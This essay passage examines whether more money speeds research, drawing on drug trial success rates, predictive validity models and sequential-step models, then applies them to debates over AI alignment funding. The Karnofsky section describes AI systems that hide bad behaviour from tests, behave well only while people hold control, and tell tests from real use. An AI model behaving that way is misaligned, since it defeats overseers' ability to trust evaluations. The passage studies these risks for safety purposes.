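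A decline in research productivity can partly reverse, as it did for new drugs. Drug companies' research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of drugs approved each year showed little trend for most of that time. Approvals per unit of research fell to one-eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of it by 2014.

### Paying scientists to change direction

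A funder who thinks a field is working on the wrong things can offer money for particular topics. NIH does this with targeted calls for proposals, often to fill gaps where it has no active grants. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare shared terms, and then looked at who applied. Similarity affected who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

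Getting a scientist to take up a project one standard deviation less similar to their current work took a fourfold increase in funding, or about $1 million more a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an early draft. That is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The closest possible next project is a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The difference between those two projects is about one standard deviation.

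The estimate may overstate the difficulty, because NIH often uses targeted calls for topics that scientists already avoid. Myers also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. The estimate covers people with established research records, not students who have yet to choose a subject.

Scientists who do move to new topics may produce less influential work, at least at first. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that leaving familiar topics could make research less influential, and cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund the people already working on it. This advice is sensible if those people have roughly the right approach. In Alzheimer's research, where outsiders complained that amyloid researchers already controlled the grants, following it would have narrowed the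 field.

How NIH and other funders divide their money may matter as much as the total. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a survey of researchers to estimate that allocating existing funds better would be worth about as much as another $14 billion a year.

### What happens when a field gets very large

More money usually means more researchers and more papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that new ideas replace old ones more slowly when a field publishes more papers. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers tend to stay the most cited from year to year.

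In electrical engineering, for example, the top 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that this happens because nobody can read that many papers, so researchers rely on the ones everyone already knows. Reviewers judge new work by how it relates to those well-known papers, and an unusual idea gets too little attention to spread.

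This would be a way for money to do harm, as Simon Kolstoe and others suspect it can. But the largest fields are generally older, and an old field may have settled on its main ideas because they are right. Chu and Evans call this a salient alternative in their supplement and say their analysis cannot rule it out. Citations are also a poor measure of progress on a disease. Cancer researchers now publish on the scale of the largest fields in the study, and the cancer death rate has fallen faster since 2001 than in the decade before.

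### Why companies prefer short trials

Slow tests reduce the number of ideas a field can try and affect which ideas companies are willing to pay for. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before testing a drug in people. Every extra year of trials therefore means one less year of protected sales.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer, where the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients live. They compared two prostate cancer trials. Investigators followed patients whose cancer had spread for a median of about 13 months, and those whose cancer had not spread for a median of about nine years.

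The economists matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. About 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, roughly one in ten of whom lived five years. Only about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about seven in ten of whom lived that long. Even fewer trials tested prevention.

Delay is probably a large part of the reason companies favour patients with short survival. The preference was largely absent in blood cancers, where regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint such as the disappearance of cancer cells, and it was weaker in publicly funded trials. But blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too. Companies might also favour patients who are about to die even if every trial took the same time, because these patients need help most urgently and will accept more risk.

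Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the preference for short trials. The estimate assumes that additional trials would have been as productive as existing ones. That is optimistic given the evidence of falling returns, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Extra public money is worth more where companies have a reason not to invest. Alzheimer's prevention is an obvious candidate, since a single trial takes more than six years. A larger market for the drug would help less, because the company would still lose years of its patent to the trial.

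### Trial success rates by disease

Another way to judge a field is by the share of its drugs that reach patients. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 entries on more than 21,000 compounds tested between 2000 and 2015. Two newer sources are *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (2024) and *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* from Citeline, which sells drug trial data. The table shows the chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins approval.

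| Disease area | Wong and colleagues | *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* | Citeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Brain and nervous system | 15.0% | 6.7% | – |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 7.1% | – |
| Infections | 25.2% | 15.5% | – |
| Lungs and airways | – | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Blood disorders | – | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| All areas | 13.8% | 8.5% | 6.7% |

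The counts differ considerably, partly because trial records have gaps. If a drug appears in phase 1 and phase 3 but not in phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume it passed through phase 2, which raises their rates. Cancer drugs have low rates in all three columns. Brain and nervous system drugs have above-average rates in the first column and somewhat below-average rates in the second, so Alzheimer's drugs do far worse than their category as a whole.

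The overall success rate also fell, from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% later, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. IQVIA (2026), which counts differently, reports that success rates are now steady but that development takes as long as at any time in the past decade.

### Why cancer's success rate is so low

Cancer has had more research money than almost any other disease and has one of the lowest trial success rates. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has used trial success rates in arguing about research money, but at least three causes other than funding would also produce cancer's low rate.

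Companies test each cancer drug on many types of cancer. Most of these studies count each pairing of a drug and a disease as a separate "programme", so a drug that fails in nine types of cancer and works in the tenth has a success rate of 10%. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's main disease, cancer's rate rose from 3.4% to 11.4%. Counting by drug also raises the rate across medicine. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the chance that a compound wins at least one approval at about 14%.

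Cancer is also biologically harder. *The French multicentric molecular analysis platforms and personalized medicine trials* attributes failures in cancer mainly to trials that assumed everyone with the same type of tumour was biologically identical. Consistent with this, cancer programmes that selected patients by a biological marker, such as a mutation, succeeded 10.7% of the time in Wong and colleagues' data, against 1.6% for the rest. Some of that gap probably exists because companies have a marker only when they already understand how the drug works.

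The early evidence for cancer drugs is often weak as well. Many phase 2 cancer trials have no comparison group and measure whether tumours shrink, which does not reliably predict whether patients live longer. About 36% of cancer programmes that reached phase 3 won approval, compared with 59% across all diseases. More drugs will fail in late trials if a field advances them on weak evidence, however much money it has.

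Money could still be part of the explanation. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* partly blames crowding after large increases in funding, because a drug that is neither the first nor the best of its kind may have no market. But a lower success rate is not the same as less success. Suppose a field can afford to test only its ten best ideas, each with a 20% chance, and expects two new drugs. More money lets it test 90 weaker ideas at 2% each:

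$$10 \times 0.20 + 90 \times 0.02 = 2 + 1.8 = 3.8$$

The success rate falls from 20% to 3.8%, but patients get nearly twice as many drugs. The success rate alone is not enough to judge whether the extra 1.8 drugs were worth 90 more trials.

Causation can also run from success to funding. Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the 2018 study, told MIT Sloan that investors are likely to put more money into diseases whose success rates improve, which would make well-funded fields look better than they are. Wong and co-authors also report that cancer's success rate rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015. Research budgets did not change nearly enough in three years to explain that rise, so the rate must depend heavily on chance or on which drugs happen to be finishing their trials.

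### Why more output may not mean a solution in time

More funding produces more papers, but the extra papers may be ordinary. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) found that scholars published more after winning US grants for education research, but their papers did not receive more citations on average or appear in more highly cited journals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI writing tools. NIH projects whose grant documents showed heavy use of these tools went on to produce about 5% more papers than those with light use, but few of the additional papers were among the most cited.

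The increase in NIH's Alzheimer's budget shows how far these measures are from a cure. The annual budget rose by about $3.4 billion between 2011 and 2024. At Azoulay and colleagues' rate of one drug per $1.5 billion, each year of that extra spending would eventually lead to about two approved drugs, perhaps one of them for dementia. This calculation extrapolates much too far from an estimate based on small windfalls. Even if it were right, the drug might only ease symptoms, as memantine does, and it might arrive 20 years later.

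Statistical methods need many similar events, and solutions to major problems are rare. Azoulay and colleagues could estimate the effect of funding on patents because companies file thousands of them, but 25 years of data included too few approved drugs for a reliable estimate. The invention of the first HIV vaccine will be a single event, so no study of this kind can estimate how much sooner it would happen with twice the money.

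## Models of why more effort can fail to help

Some researchers use simplified models because no statistical study can show what ten times the money would do for a single unsolved problem. A model can show what would have to be true for a large increase in effort to make little difference, but it can't prove that more money would be useless.

### Better tests or more candidates

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for finding drugs improved enormously. One chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s as in 1980, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley suspected that the tests researchers use to decide which candidates to pursue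 had cancelled out these gains.

In one model, drug development is a search. A company has thousands of candidate molecules and can't try them all in patients, so it scores each one with a cheaper test, for example in mice. Each molecule also has a true value, which is how well it would work in people, but nobody knows that value yet. Predictive validity is the correlation between the scores and the true values. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the molecules perfectly, and 0 means that choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

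A simplified version of the model fits in two lines. Suppose that scores and true values both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $Y$ is a molecule's score, $R$ its true value and $\rho$ the correlation, then

$$R = \rho Y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything the test misses. When the company picks the molecule with the highest score, it selects for a large $Y$ but not for a large $\varepsilon$, which still averages zero. The expected true value of the chosen molecule is therefore

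$$\rho \times M_N$$

where $M_N$ is the highest score one would expect among $N$ molecules.

| Molecules tested | Expected highest score | Expected true value, correlation 0.5 | Expected true value, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Testing 10,000 molecules instead of 1,000 raises the expected value from 1.62 to 1.93. Improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 while still testing 1,000 molecules raises it to 1.94.

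Testing more molecules helps so little because extreme scores quickly become very rare. About one molecule in 740 scores above 3, one in 32,000 above 4, and one in 3.5 million above 5. Testing 10,000 molecules instead of 1,000 therefore raises the best score by only 19%, about the same proportion as an increase in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 (20%). The company would have to test more than ten billion molecules to double the expected value without improving the correlation.

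A drug company needs a molecule good enough to win approval, so Scannell and Bosley's own model has a pass mark. They calculated what share of the molecules that do well on the test would succeed if between one in 100 and one in 100,000 of all molecules were good. Over much of that range, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than increasing the volume tenfold, and sometimes it could offset a 100-fold change. With a very poor test, extra volume hardly helped.

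*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one molecule in 1,000 is good and a company tests 10,000. Improving the correlation between test results and how well molecules work in people from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that a selected molecule will work, from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement by testing more molecules, the company would need to test about 40 times as many.

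One good test works better than several mediocre ones in a row. Scannell and Bosley consider a case where a tenth of molecules are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients finds one good molecule for every 14 screened. With three successive tests that each have a correlation of 0.6, finding one takes 70, and a larger share of the molecules that pass are bad. Adding a second test can even make the choice worse if it mostly agrees with the first and only weakly with results in patients.

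These results depend on good candidates being rare, so they apply much more to early research than to phase 3 trials. Scannell and Bosley often got similar results when they used distributions other than the normal distribution.

### How well the model fits the history of medicine

Antibiotics provide a striking example. In 1932, after screening probably no more than several hundred dyes, Gerhard Domagk found one that protected mice from streptococcus. An improved version became Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. Decades later, the drug company GSK ran 67 screening campaigns with up to 500,000 compounds each and found no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people.

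GSK's screens checked whether a compound acted on an isolated bacterial protein. In a sick patient, the compound also has to get into the bacterium, past barriers and pumps that keep chemicals out. Domagk tested compounds in infected mice, which checked all of this at once. He was also able to find a drug that did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body had to convert it into its active form.

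Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds, chosen with a correlation of 0.8, is more likely to work than the best of ten million chosen with a correlation of 0.2. The simplified formula gives the same ranking, with expected values of about 2.2 and 1.1. But nobody measured those two correlations. GSK was also looking for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and its chemical collections may have been poorly suited to the task.

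The history of stroke drugs is better evidence, because researchers know what went wrong with some of the tests. By 2007 at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animals with strokes. Doctors had tried 97 of them in people, and only two clearly worked. Researchers typically gave one of the failed drugs, tirilazad, to animals 10 minutes after a stroke, but to people five hours after. They already knew that a blocked blood vessel causes this kind of stroke, so researchers can understand the cause of a disease fairly well and still test treatments badly.

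Cancer drug screening seems to have favoured drugs that work on fast-growing cancers. From 1955 the National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two fast-growing mouse leukaemias. Some human blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs that emerged from the screening worked well in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia but had limited use in most others. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth speed predicts how tumours respond to these drugs. The same pattern appears in Alzheimer's research, where mouse models also led to a series of failed drugs.

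Scannell and Bosley also suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Tests of stomach acid, for example, produced such effective drugs that companies had little reason to keep using the tests. Poor tests stay in use because the diseases they are meant to model remain uncured. The average quality of the tests in use would then fall over time, and a funder who arrived late would mostly be paying to use bad ones.

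This is plausible but difficult to check. Companies almost never give rejected molecules to patients, so nobody can calculate the correlation across all candidates. Scannell and Bosley object that people who blame expensive research on a lack of "low-hanging fruit" are arguing in a circle, because they use the high cost as evidence that the easy discoveries are gone. Their own explanation is also circular if the only evidence that a test was poor is that the drugs failed. Scannell runs a consultancy whose clients include firms that sell disease models, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

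### Discoveries that must come in order

More researchers can also fail to help because some steps have to wait for others. An HIV vaccine team can't design the second dose well until it has seen what the first one does. Suppose that a solution requires $s$ years of steps that must happen one after another, plus $w$ researcher-years of work that any number of people can share. With $n$ researchers,

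$$\text{time} = s + \frac{w}{n}$$

If $s$ is 15 years and $w$ is 2,000 researcher-years, the results are as follows.

| Researchers | Steps in order | Shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 years | 20 years | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 2 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 15 years | 0.2 years | 15.2 years |

The first tenfold increase in researchers saves 18 years and the next saves less than two. If the deadline is 20 years away, a field with 100 researchers will miss it and one with 400 will just meet it, but no number of researchers can meet a ten-year deadline. People who disagree about whether money helps may be thinking of fields of different sizes or of different deadlines.

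These numbers are invented, but HIV vaccines give a rough idea of a realistic value for $s$. Even if everything works, waiting for the next efficacy trial, running it and then running a licensing trial would take about 13 years. Hiring more immunologists would do little to shorten the trials.

The size of $s$ also depends on where the count starts. COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year counting from the virus's genetic sequence, but decades counting from the first work on messenger RNA vaccines. The Institute for Progress notes that much of that earlier work came from researchers who were not mainly targeting coronaviruses. By 2020 most of the steps that had to be done in order were finished, and money could speed up most of the remaining work.

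Some of the time in $s$ may not be as fixed as it looks. Suppose that researchers are stuck on one step, each attempt takes two years, and each has a one in five chance of working. If they try one idea at a time, they will need ten years on average. If five teams try different ideas at once, the chance that at least one succeeds in each round is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

and the average wait falls to about three years. Extra money can therefore shorten a sequence if it pays for different ideas. It does much less if all five teams try versions of the same one.

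New tools can shorten the sequence too. The replicon that made it practical to test hepatitis C drugs drew on earlier work with other viruses. Scientists had made replicons from poliovirus by 1988 and from two closer relatives of hepatitis C in 1997 and 1998. A larger hepatitis C programme might have reached the same idea sooner, or it might only have produced more false leads while researchers working on other viruses developed the technique.

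In this formula, extra researchers never slow a field down. They could do so only if it also included a delay that grew with the size of the field. If every 1,000 researchers added a year, because everyone had more papers to read and more rivals to keep up with, 1,000 people would need 18 years and 10,000 would need 25. Chu and Evans found that new ideas replace old ones more slowly in large fields, which suggests that such a delay might exist, but they did not measure it in years.

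### The Moon, the ghetto and three rules

Supporters of the War on Cancer often compared it to the Moon landing. In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not do more for people in its urban ghettos. He returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson 2011), where he pointed out that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases while methods of educating children had hardly improved.

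Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, suggests that fields advance when people can run well-defined experiments and get clear, reliable feedback. A teaching method that succeeds in one school often fails in another, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson thinks that spending heavily to improve practice is unlikely to succeed where understanding is weak. The obvious alternative is to fund the underlying science, but that may also take a long time.

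In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can fix. The ASU News article *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them.

1. **The technology embodies the cause and effect.** It does most of the work of getting from problem to solution. A vaccine protects a child even in a badly run health system.
2. **Success is easy to judge.** People can agree on whether it works, using fairly uncontroversial criteria.
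3. **A working technical core already exists.** Researchers are improving something that works, as vaccine developers have done since Jenner.

The table applies the rules to each medical problem at the time when political leaders or officials set their hopes on solving it.

| Problem | Technology embodies cause and effect? | Success easy to judge? | Working core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1971 | In childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease, largely; in most solid tumours, no | In a trial, usually; for the whole country, experts argued for decades | Drug combinations for a few cancers |
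| HIV vaccine, 1984 | A good vaccine would, but nobody knew how to make one | Yes, though slowly, and small effects are hard to confirm | For other viruses, but not for HIV |
| Alzheimer's drugs, 2012 | Unknown | No, because decline is slow and people disagree about how much slowing matters | None that slowed the disease |

The table lists more than one answer for cancer. Nelson wondered in 2002 why doctors could cure Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer. Scannell and colleagues' account of fast-growing test tumours probably explains part of the difference.

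The rules also don't account for the decline in smoking, which reduced cancer deaths more than any drug did but required governments to change people's behaviour. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whose 1966 idea of the "technological fix" Pielke describes, thought that persuading people to change was usually harder than building something.

The success of an HIV vaccine is reasonably easy to judge, but the technical core for developing one is weak. In *How Medical Know-how Progresses*, Nelson (2007) used HIV vaccines as an example of a clear need that existing methods were too weak to meet. The AMP trials have since provided part of a core by showing that the right antibody can prevent infection with sensitive strains.

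Alzheimer's drugs fared worst in 2012. They look better now that researchers have two approved antibodies to improve on, but success is still hard to judge.

Sarewitz said governments should describe research on problems that fail the rules as a long-term search for knowledge with "a significant chance of failure". He did not conclude that they should refuse to fund it. His position supports the view that money does not guarantee a solution by a given date, but it does not show that money adds little.

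People can also stretch the rules to fit a result they already know. In early 2020 a sceptic could have said that COVID-19 vaccines had no working core, because regulators had never approved a messenger RNA vaccine. Pielke, writing after the vaccines worked, counts the earlier messenger RNA research as the core. The rules also don't explain where the first working version comes from.

Like the smallpox vaccine and lithium, some of Nelson's own examples weaken the case for understanding a disease before trying to treat it. In the eighteenth century, James Lind's trial on sailors showed that citrus fruit prevented scurvy, long before anyone knew about vitamins. More recently, surgeons transformed cataract treatment by replacing the clouded lens with a plastic one, an advance that owed little to new knowledge of the eye.

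### Money can buy better tests

A funder who takes predictive validity seriously might spend the same amount differently. Scannell and colleagues calculate that improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth nearly as much to a drug company as doubling its profit on every drug. They also describe a first step that would cost far less than a single large trial. An expert would spend several weeks drawing up criteria for judging rodent models of Alzheimer's, then a week or two assessing each model. The assessment could stop a company from relying on a bad model, though it would not produce a better one.

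Drug companies have little reason to pay for better tests. A company can patent a new molecule, but much of the benefit of a better test goes to its rivals, for instance when staff change jobs or trial results become public. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research firms, which carry out tests and trials for drug companies, were worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies.

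Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same diseases should share the cost of building and checking tests. They doubt that universities are well suited to this slow, routine work, although the hepatitis C replicon came from a university.

Money can therefore change the correlation, shorten some of the sequential steps and help to create a technical core, all of which the models treat as fixed. None of the models can predict when a problem will be solved, because nobody knows these quantities in advance. In 2007 Nelson cited cystic fibrosis as a disease that scientists had not cured despite having known its genetic cause for some time. In 2019 the FDA approved a three-drug combination that helps most patients but does not cure them. Nobody could have used these models in 2007 to tell whether that treatment was 12 or 40 years away.

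## How the parallel with AI alignment is argued

Most people who compare AI alignment with medicine do so on LessWrong and related online forums, where alignment researchers discuss one another's work. Few discuss the medical history in detail. The most detailed comparison, which is about cancer, appeared in the comments under a post about grants.

### Wentworth's argument from cancer

In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), John Wentworth reported that funders of alignment research had begun to run short of money. One funding round had $5 million to distribute and received about 600 applications, requesting roughly $150 million in total. When a reader suggested government money, Wentworth answered that he would rather the field had no funding than public funding. Another reader then asked how a field with $100 billion a year could possibly make less progress. That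 sum is more than a thousand times what the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent on AI safety in 2022, which was a little over $70 million.

Wentworth answered with the War on Cancer.

1. A politician "blindly pumps money" into cancer research. Cancer drugs now pass clinical trials much less often than other drugs. Wentworth thinks it plausible that with a tenth of the funding, the pass rate would return to normal and patients would benefit about as much as they do today.
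2. Roughly average researchers, not the best ones, determine which work becomes popular in a technical field. Wentworth calls this the "median researcher" problem.
3. If most people in a field do useless work, they will come to define success in ways that suit that work, and will defend those definitions against critics.
4. A government that put $100 billion into alignment would attract a flood of projects that were about alignment in name only. These would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would decide who got attention and then who got grants.

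Wentworth illustrates the result with a folk tale. A farmer forces a leprechaun to show him the tree where its gold is buried, ties a ribbon around the tree and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Similarly, good work might still exist in a swollen research field, but newcomers and funders couldn't find it.

He concedes that cancer research has made steady progress anyway, because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. He thinks alignment has no equally good source of ground truth, so he expects the same process to do more damage there.

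Wentworth objects to money from people who can't judge the work, which is a narrower conclusion than the cancer story suggests. He is confident that undirected money would do less than a tenth of the good expected from scaling up today's results in proportion to funding. He is unsure whether it would do harm before counting research that also makes AI systems more capable, and expects clear harm after counting it. His post still urges wealthy readers to donate to alignment, and he thinks private funders have judged the work much better than a government would.

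### Testing the inference from trial pass rates

The claim about a tenth of the funding is easy to check against published success rates. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes entering trials won approval, compared with 13.8% across all diseases. Suppose a tenfold cut in funding left a tenth as many programmes, and their success rate recovered to 13.8%. The number of approvals, as a share of today's, would be

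$$0.1 \times \frac{13.8}{3.4} \approx 0.41$$

so patients would lose about 59% of new cancer approvals. The two newer sets of figures show a smaller gap between cancer and other diseases, and with those the loss would be 79% or 86%. To keep approvals level, the success rate would have to rise tenfold, to 34%. Even heart drugs managed only 25.5%.

Wentworth could still be right if the missing drugs were the least useful ones, or if the number of trials didn't shrink in proportion to the budget. But the pass rates alone are no reason to think patients would do about as well.

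Cancer drugs' low pass rate also has causes other than funding, such as the practice of testing each drug on many types of tumour. Wentworth assumes that cancer research would resemble the rest of medicine if not for its funding, but a chart comparing diseases at one point in time can't show that. A proper test would track cancer's pass rate as its budget grew.

Most of the money wasn't spent blindly either, since much of it paid for basic cell biology. The search for cancer viruses is a better example of what Wentworth fears, because contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Even in that case, outside scientists recognised the poor research without waiting for a clinical trial, although they didn't see that the focus on RNA viruses was a mistake.

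### Replies about the size of the field

One commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* agreed that more funding stops helping at some point, but thought alignment was far from that point. The field had fewer researchers than linguistics, which is a fairly small academic subject.

Another commenter pointed to machine learning, the field that produced today's AI models. It still makes good progress even though it is huge and, the commenter believed, largely publicly funded. Its top conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive, and experiments soon show whether a method works. Alignment research with similar feedback, such as work on interpretability, might also grow without getting worse.

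Wentworth replied that the dangerous failures are the ones that give no feedback in advance. If people can see a problem coming, they hardly need research to stop it. A field that grew wherever feedback was good would therefore ignore the worst risks.

If Wentworth is right about this, his own preferred research lacks a check too. A commenter asked whether he was claiming that nobody can tell good alignment research from bad and, if someone can, why private funders should be better at it than public ones. Wentworth answered that private funders had at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable, whereas a politician would defer to whichever experts the field had already promoted. The commenter, who had talked to funders, thought they mostly went by superficial signs too, but neither he nor Wentworth offered data.

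The same critic gave pure mathematics as an example of public money working well. By the critic's count, France has 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, and the much larger United States has 15. The critic attributed France's success to its many secure, publicly funded posts. Someone objected that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The objection seems stronger, because France's success shows what public money can do in a field where results can be checked about as reliably as in any field.

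In a separate exchange on the forum, two participants disagreed about what a funder should conclude from the lack of results so far. One argued that alignment is a single problem, so progress may come all at once, and that getting little from $100 million a year doesn't show that $100 billion would fail. The other replied that AI capabilities research has had breakthroughs every few years, each building on earlier ones, while alignment has had none that the whole field recognises. If a solution needs several insights in sequence, more money can't speed it up much. This is the same reasoning as in the model of sequential steps, and the disagreement is again over an unknown number.

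Writers also disagree about whether newcomers help. When about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, one writer argued that the field probably needed tens of thousands for several decades. A critic answered that many of the most promising researchers were already busy dealing with newcomers. Top researchers had often told the critic that their research environment got worse as people with less background arrived. The critic also expected that a large group of researchers would pursue measures that had little connection to progress. Both writers could be right if early newcomers slow a field down and later ones speed it up.

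### The median researcher problem

Wentworth set out this step separately in *The Median Researcher Problem*. His main example is psychology, where many published findings did not hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. People had warned about the field's poor statistics long before, but practices did not change. Wentworth calls his evidence weak and says he mostly believes the claim from watching how people decide which research to share.

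Commenters suggested other explanations, including that heads of laboratories may matter more than average researchers because they decide what their staff get rewarded for. One commenter remembered a scientist who knew that the field's foundations were shaky but said this was how the game was played. Another thought a small minority has most of the influence because it publishes most of the work in top journals and trains most of the students. A third pointed out that average engineers copy the best ones, whose machines visibly work better.

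These explanations lead to different remedies. If average researchers can't recognise bad work, a funder should be careful about whom it brings in. If they recognise it but have no reason to object, the funder should change what it rewards, and growth of the field is less of a danger.

An invented example shows how much of Wentworth's conclusion depends on judgement getting worse. In it, reviewers fund every project they think is useful, and at first they judge 80% of projects correctly.

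| Field | Projects | Useful projects | Useful ones funded | Useless ones funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Large, with more useful work | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,900 |
| Large, with no more useful work | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 1,990 |
| Large, with no more useful work, and reviewers who guess | 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 4,975 |

In the second row, five-sixths of the funded projects are useless, but the field still does ten times as much useful work as the small one. Extra money achieves nothing in the third row and does harm in the fourth. A large number of poor projects is therefore not enough to show harm. Wentworth's argument also requires that these projects damage people's judgement, or make the good work so hard to find that nobody builds on it. Chu and Evans's finding that new ideas spread more slowly in large fields is some evidence for this, but it is based on citations.

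Wentworth later argued that the damage had already happened with much less funding. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to find out how to make an AI model reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies how AI systems could debate one another, produces small, visible results and keeps his funding. Wentworth calls Bob's behaviour "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He adds that AI companies tend to adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep building.

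The essay assumes that most alignment work is like Bob's, but allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun also thinks that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. But Wentworth's remedy would cost money too, since he wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and let them form their own community. He argues that money adds little if it keeps going to the same kind of people. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes a milder version of this argument, that enough investment would eventually solve any problem but unfocused effort becomes less and less efficient.

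### Karnofsky's laboratory mice

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety worked like car safety. Engineers crash a test car, learn roughly what would happen in a real crash, and recall the model if they missed something. He gives four reasons why an AI system could pass its tests and still be dangerous.

- **It may have learned to hide its bad behaviour.** The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years because he ran an unusually good doping operation.
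- **It may behave well only while people are in control.** King Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom.
- **Today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters.** Karnofsky compares studying them to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice.
- **Later systems may be far more capable than people.** In that case, nobody knows which lessons will still apply.

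The comparison with mice is probably the closest match to the medical cases, since many Alzheimer's drugs, stroke drugs and HIV vaccines looked promising in animals and then failed in people. Yet Karnofsky lists medical research among the fields in which tests give good evidence about the real world, rather than using it as a warning. He worries that AI development could resemble medicine without human trials. Animal results misled the developers of Alzheimer's drugs for years, but trials in patients exposed the mistakes. An AI developer might have no equivalent to a trial in patients until the system was already in use.

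In 2022, Karnofsky thought the problem with mice would be temporary. He said it wasn't yet clear that AI systems could learn to deceive their supervisors, even if researchers tried to train them to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have since become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so researchers can now directly study one of the abilities that worried him. The same ability makes good test results harder to trust, which makes the Lance Armstrong problem more pressing.

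His argument supports only the view that money doesn't guarantee a solution. He wants extra effort to go into "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show early forms of dangerous behaviour. This is much like a drug company spending money to develop a better mouse model. He also sees promise in interpretability, because examining a model's internal workings might reveal deception that doesn't show in its behaviour.

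### Soares on telling real solutions from false ones

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment, shares Wentworth's worry, but on the scale of a whole government. He doesn't base his argument on medicine.

Soares imagines that the world has halted development of more capable AI, and officials must decide who may continue. One company says its model rarely uses bad language. A second has tests showing that its model can't deceive people yet. A third plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and a fourth has arranged for its systems to report one another. Soares thinks officials couldn't tell which of these plans, if any, would work. In a mature science, several teams would have competing theories that predicted a model's faults before anyone saw them, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus.

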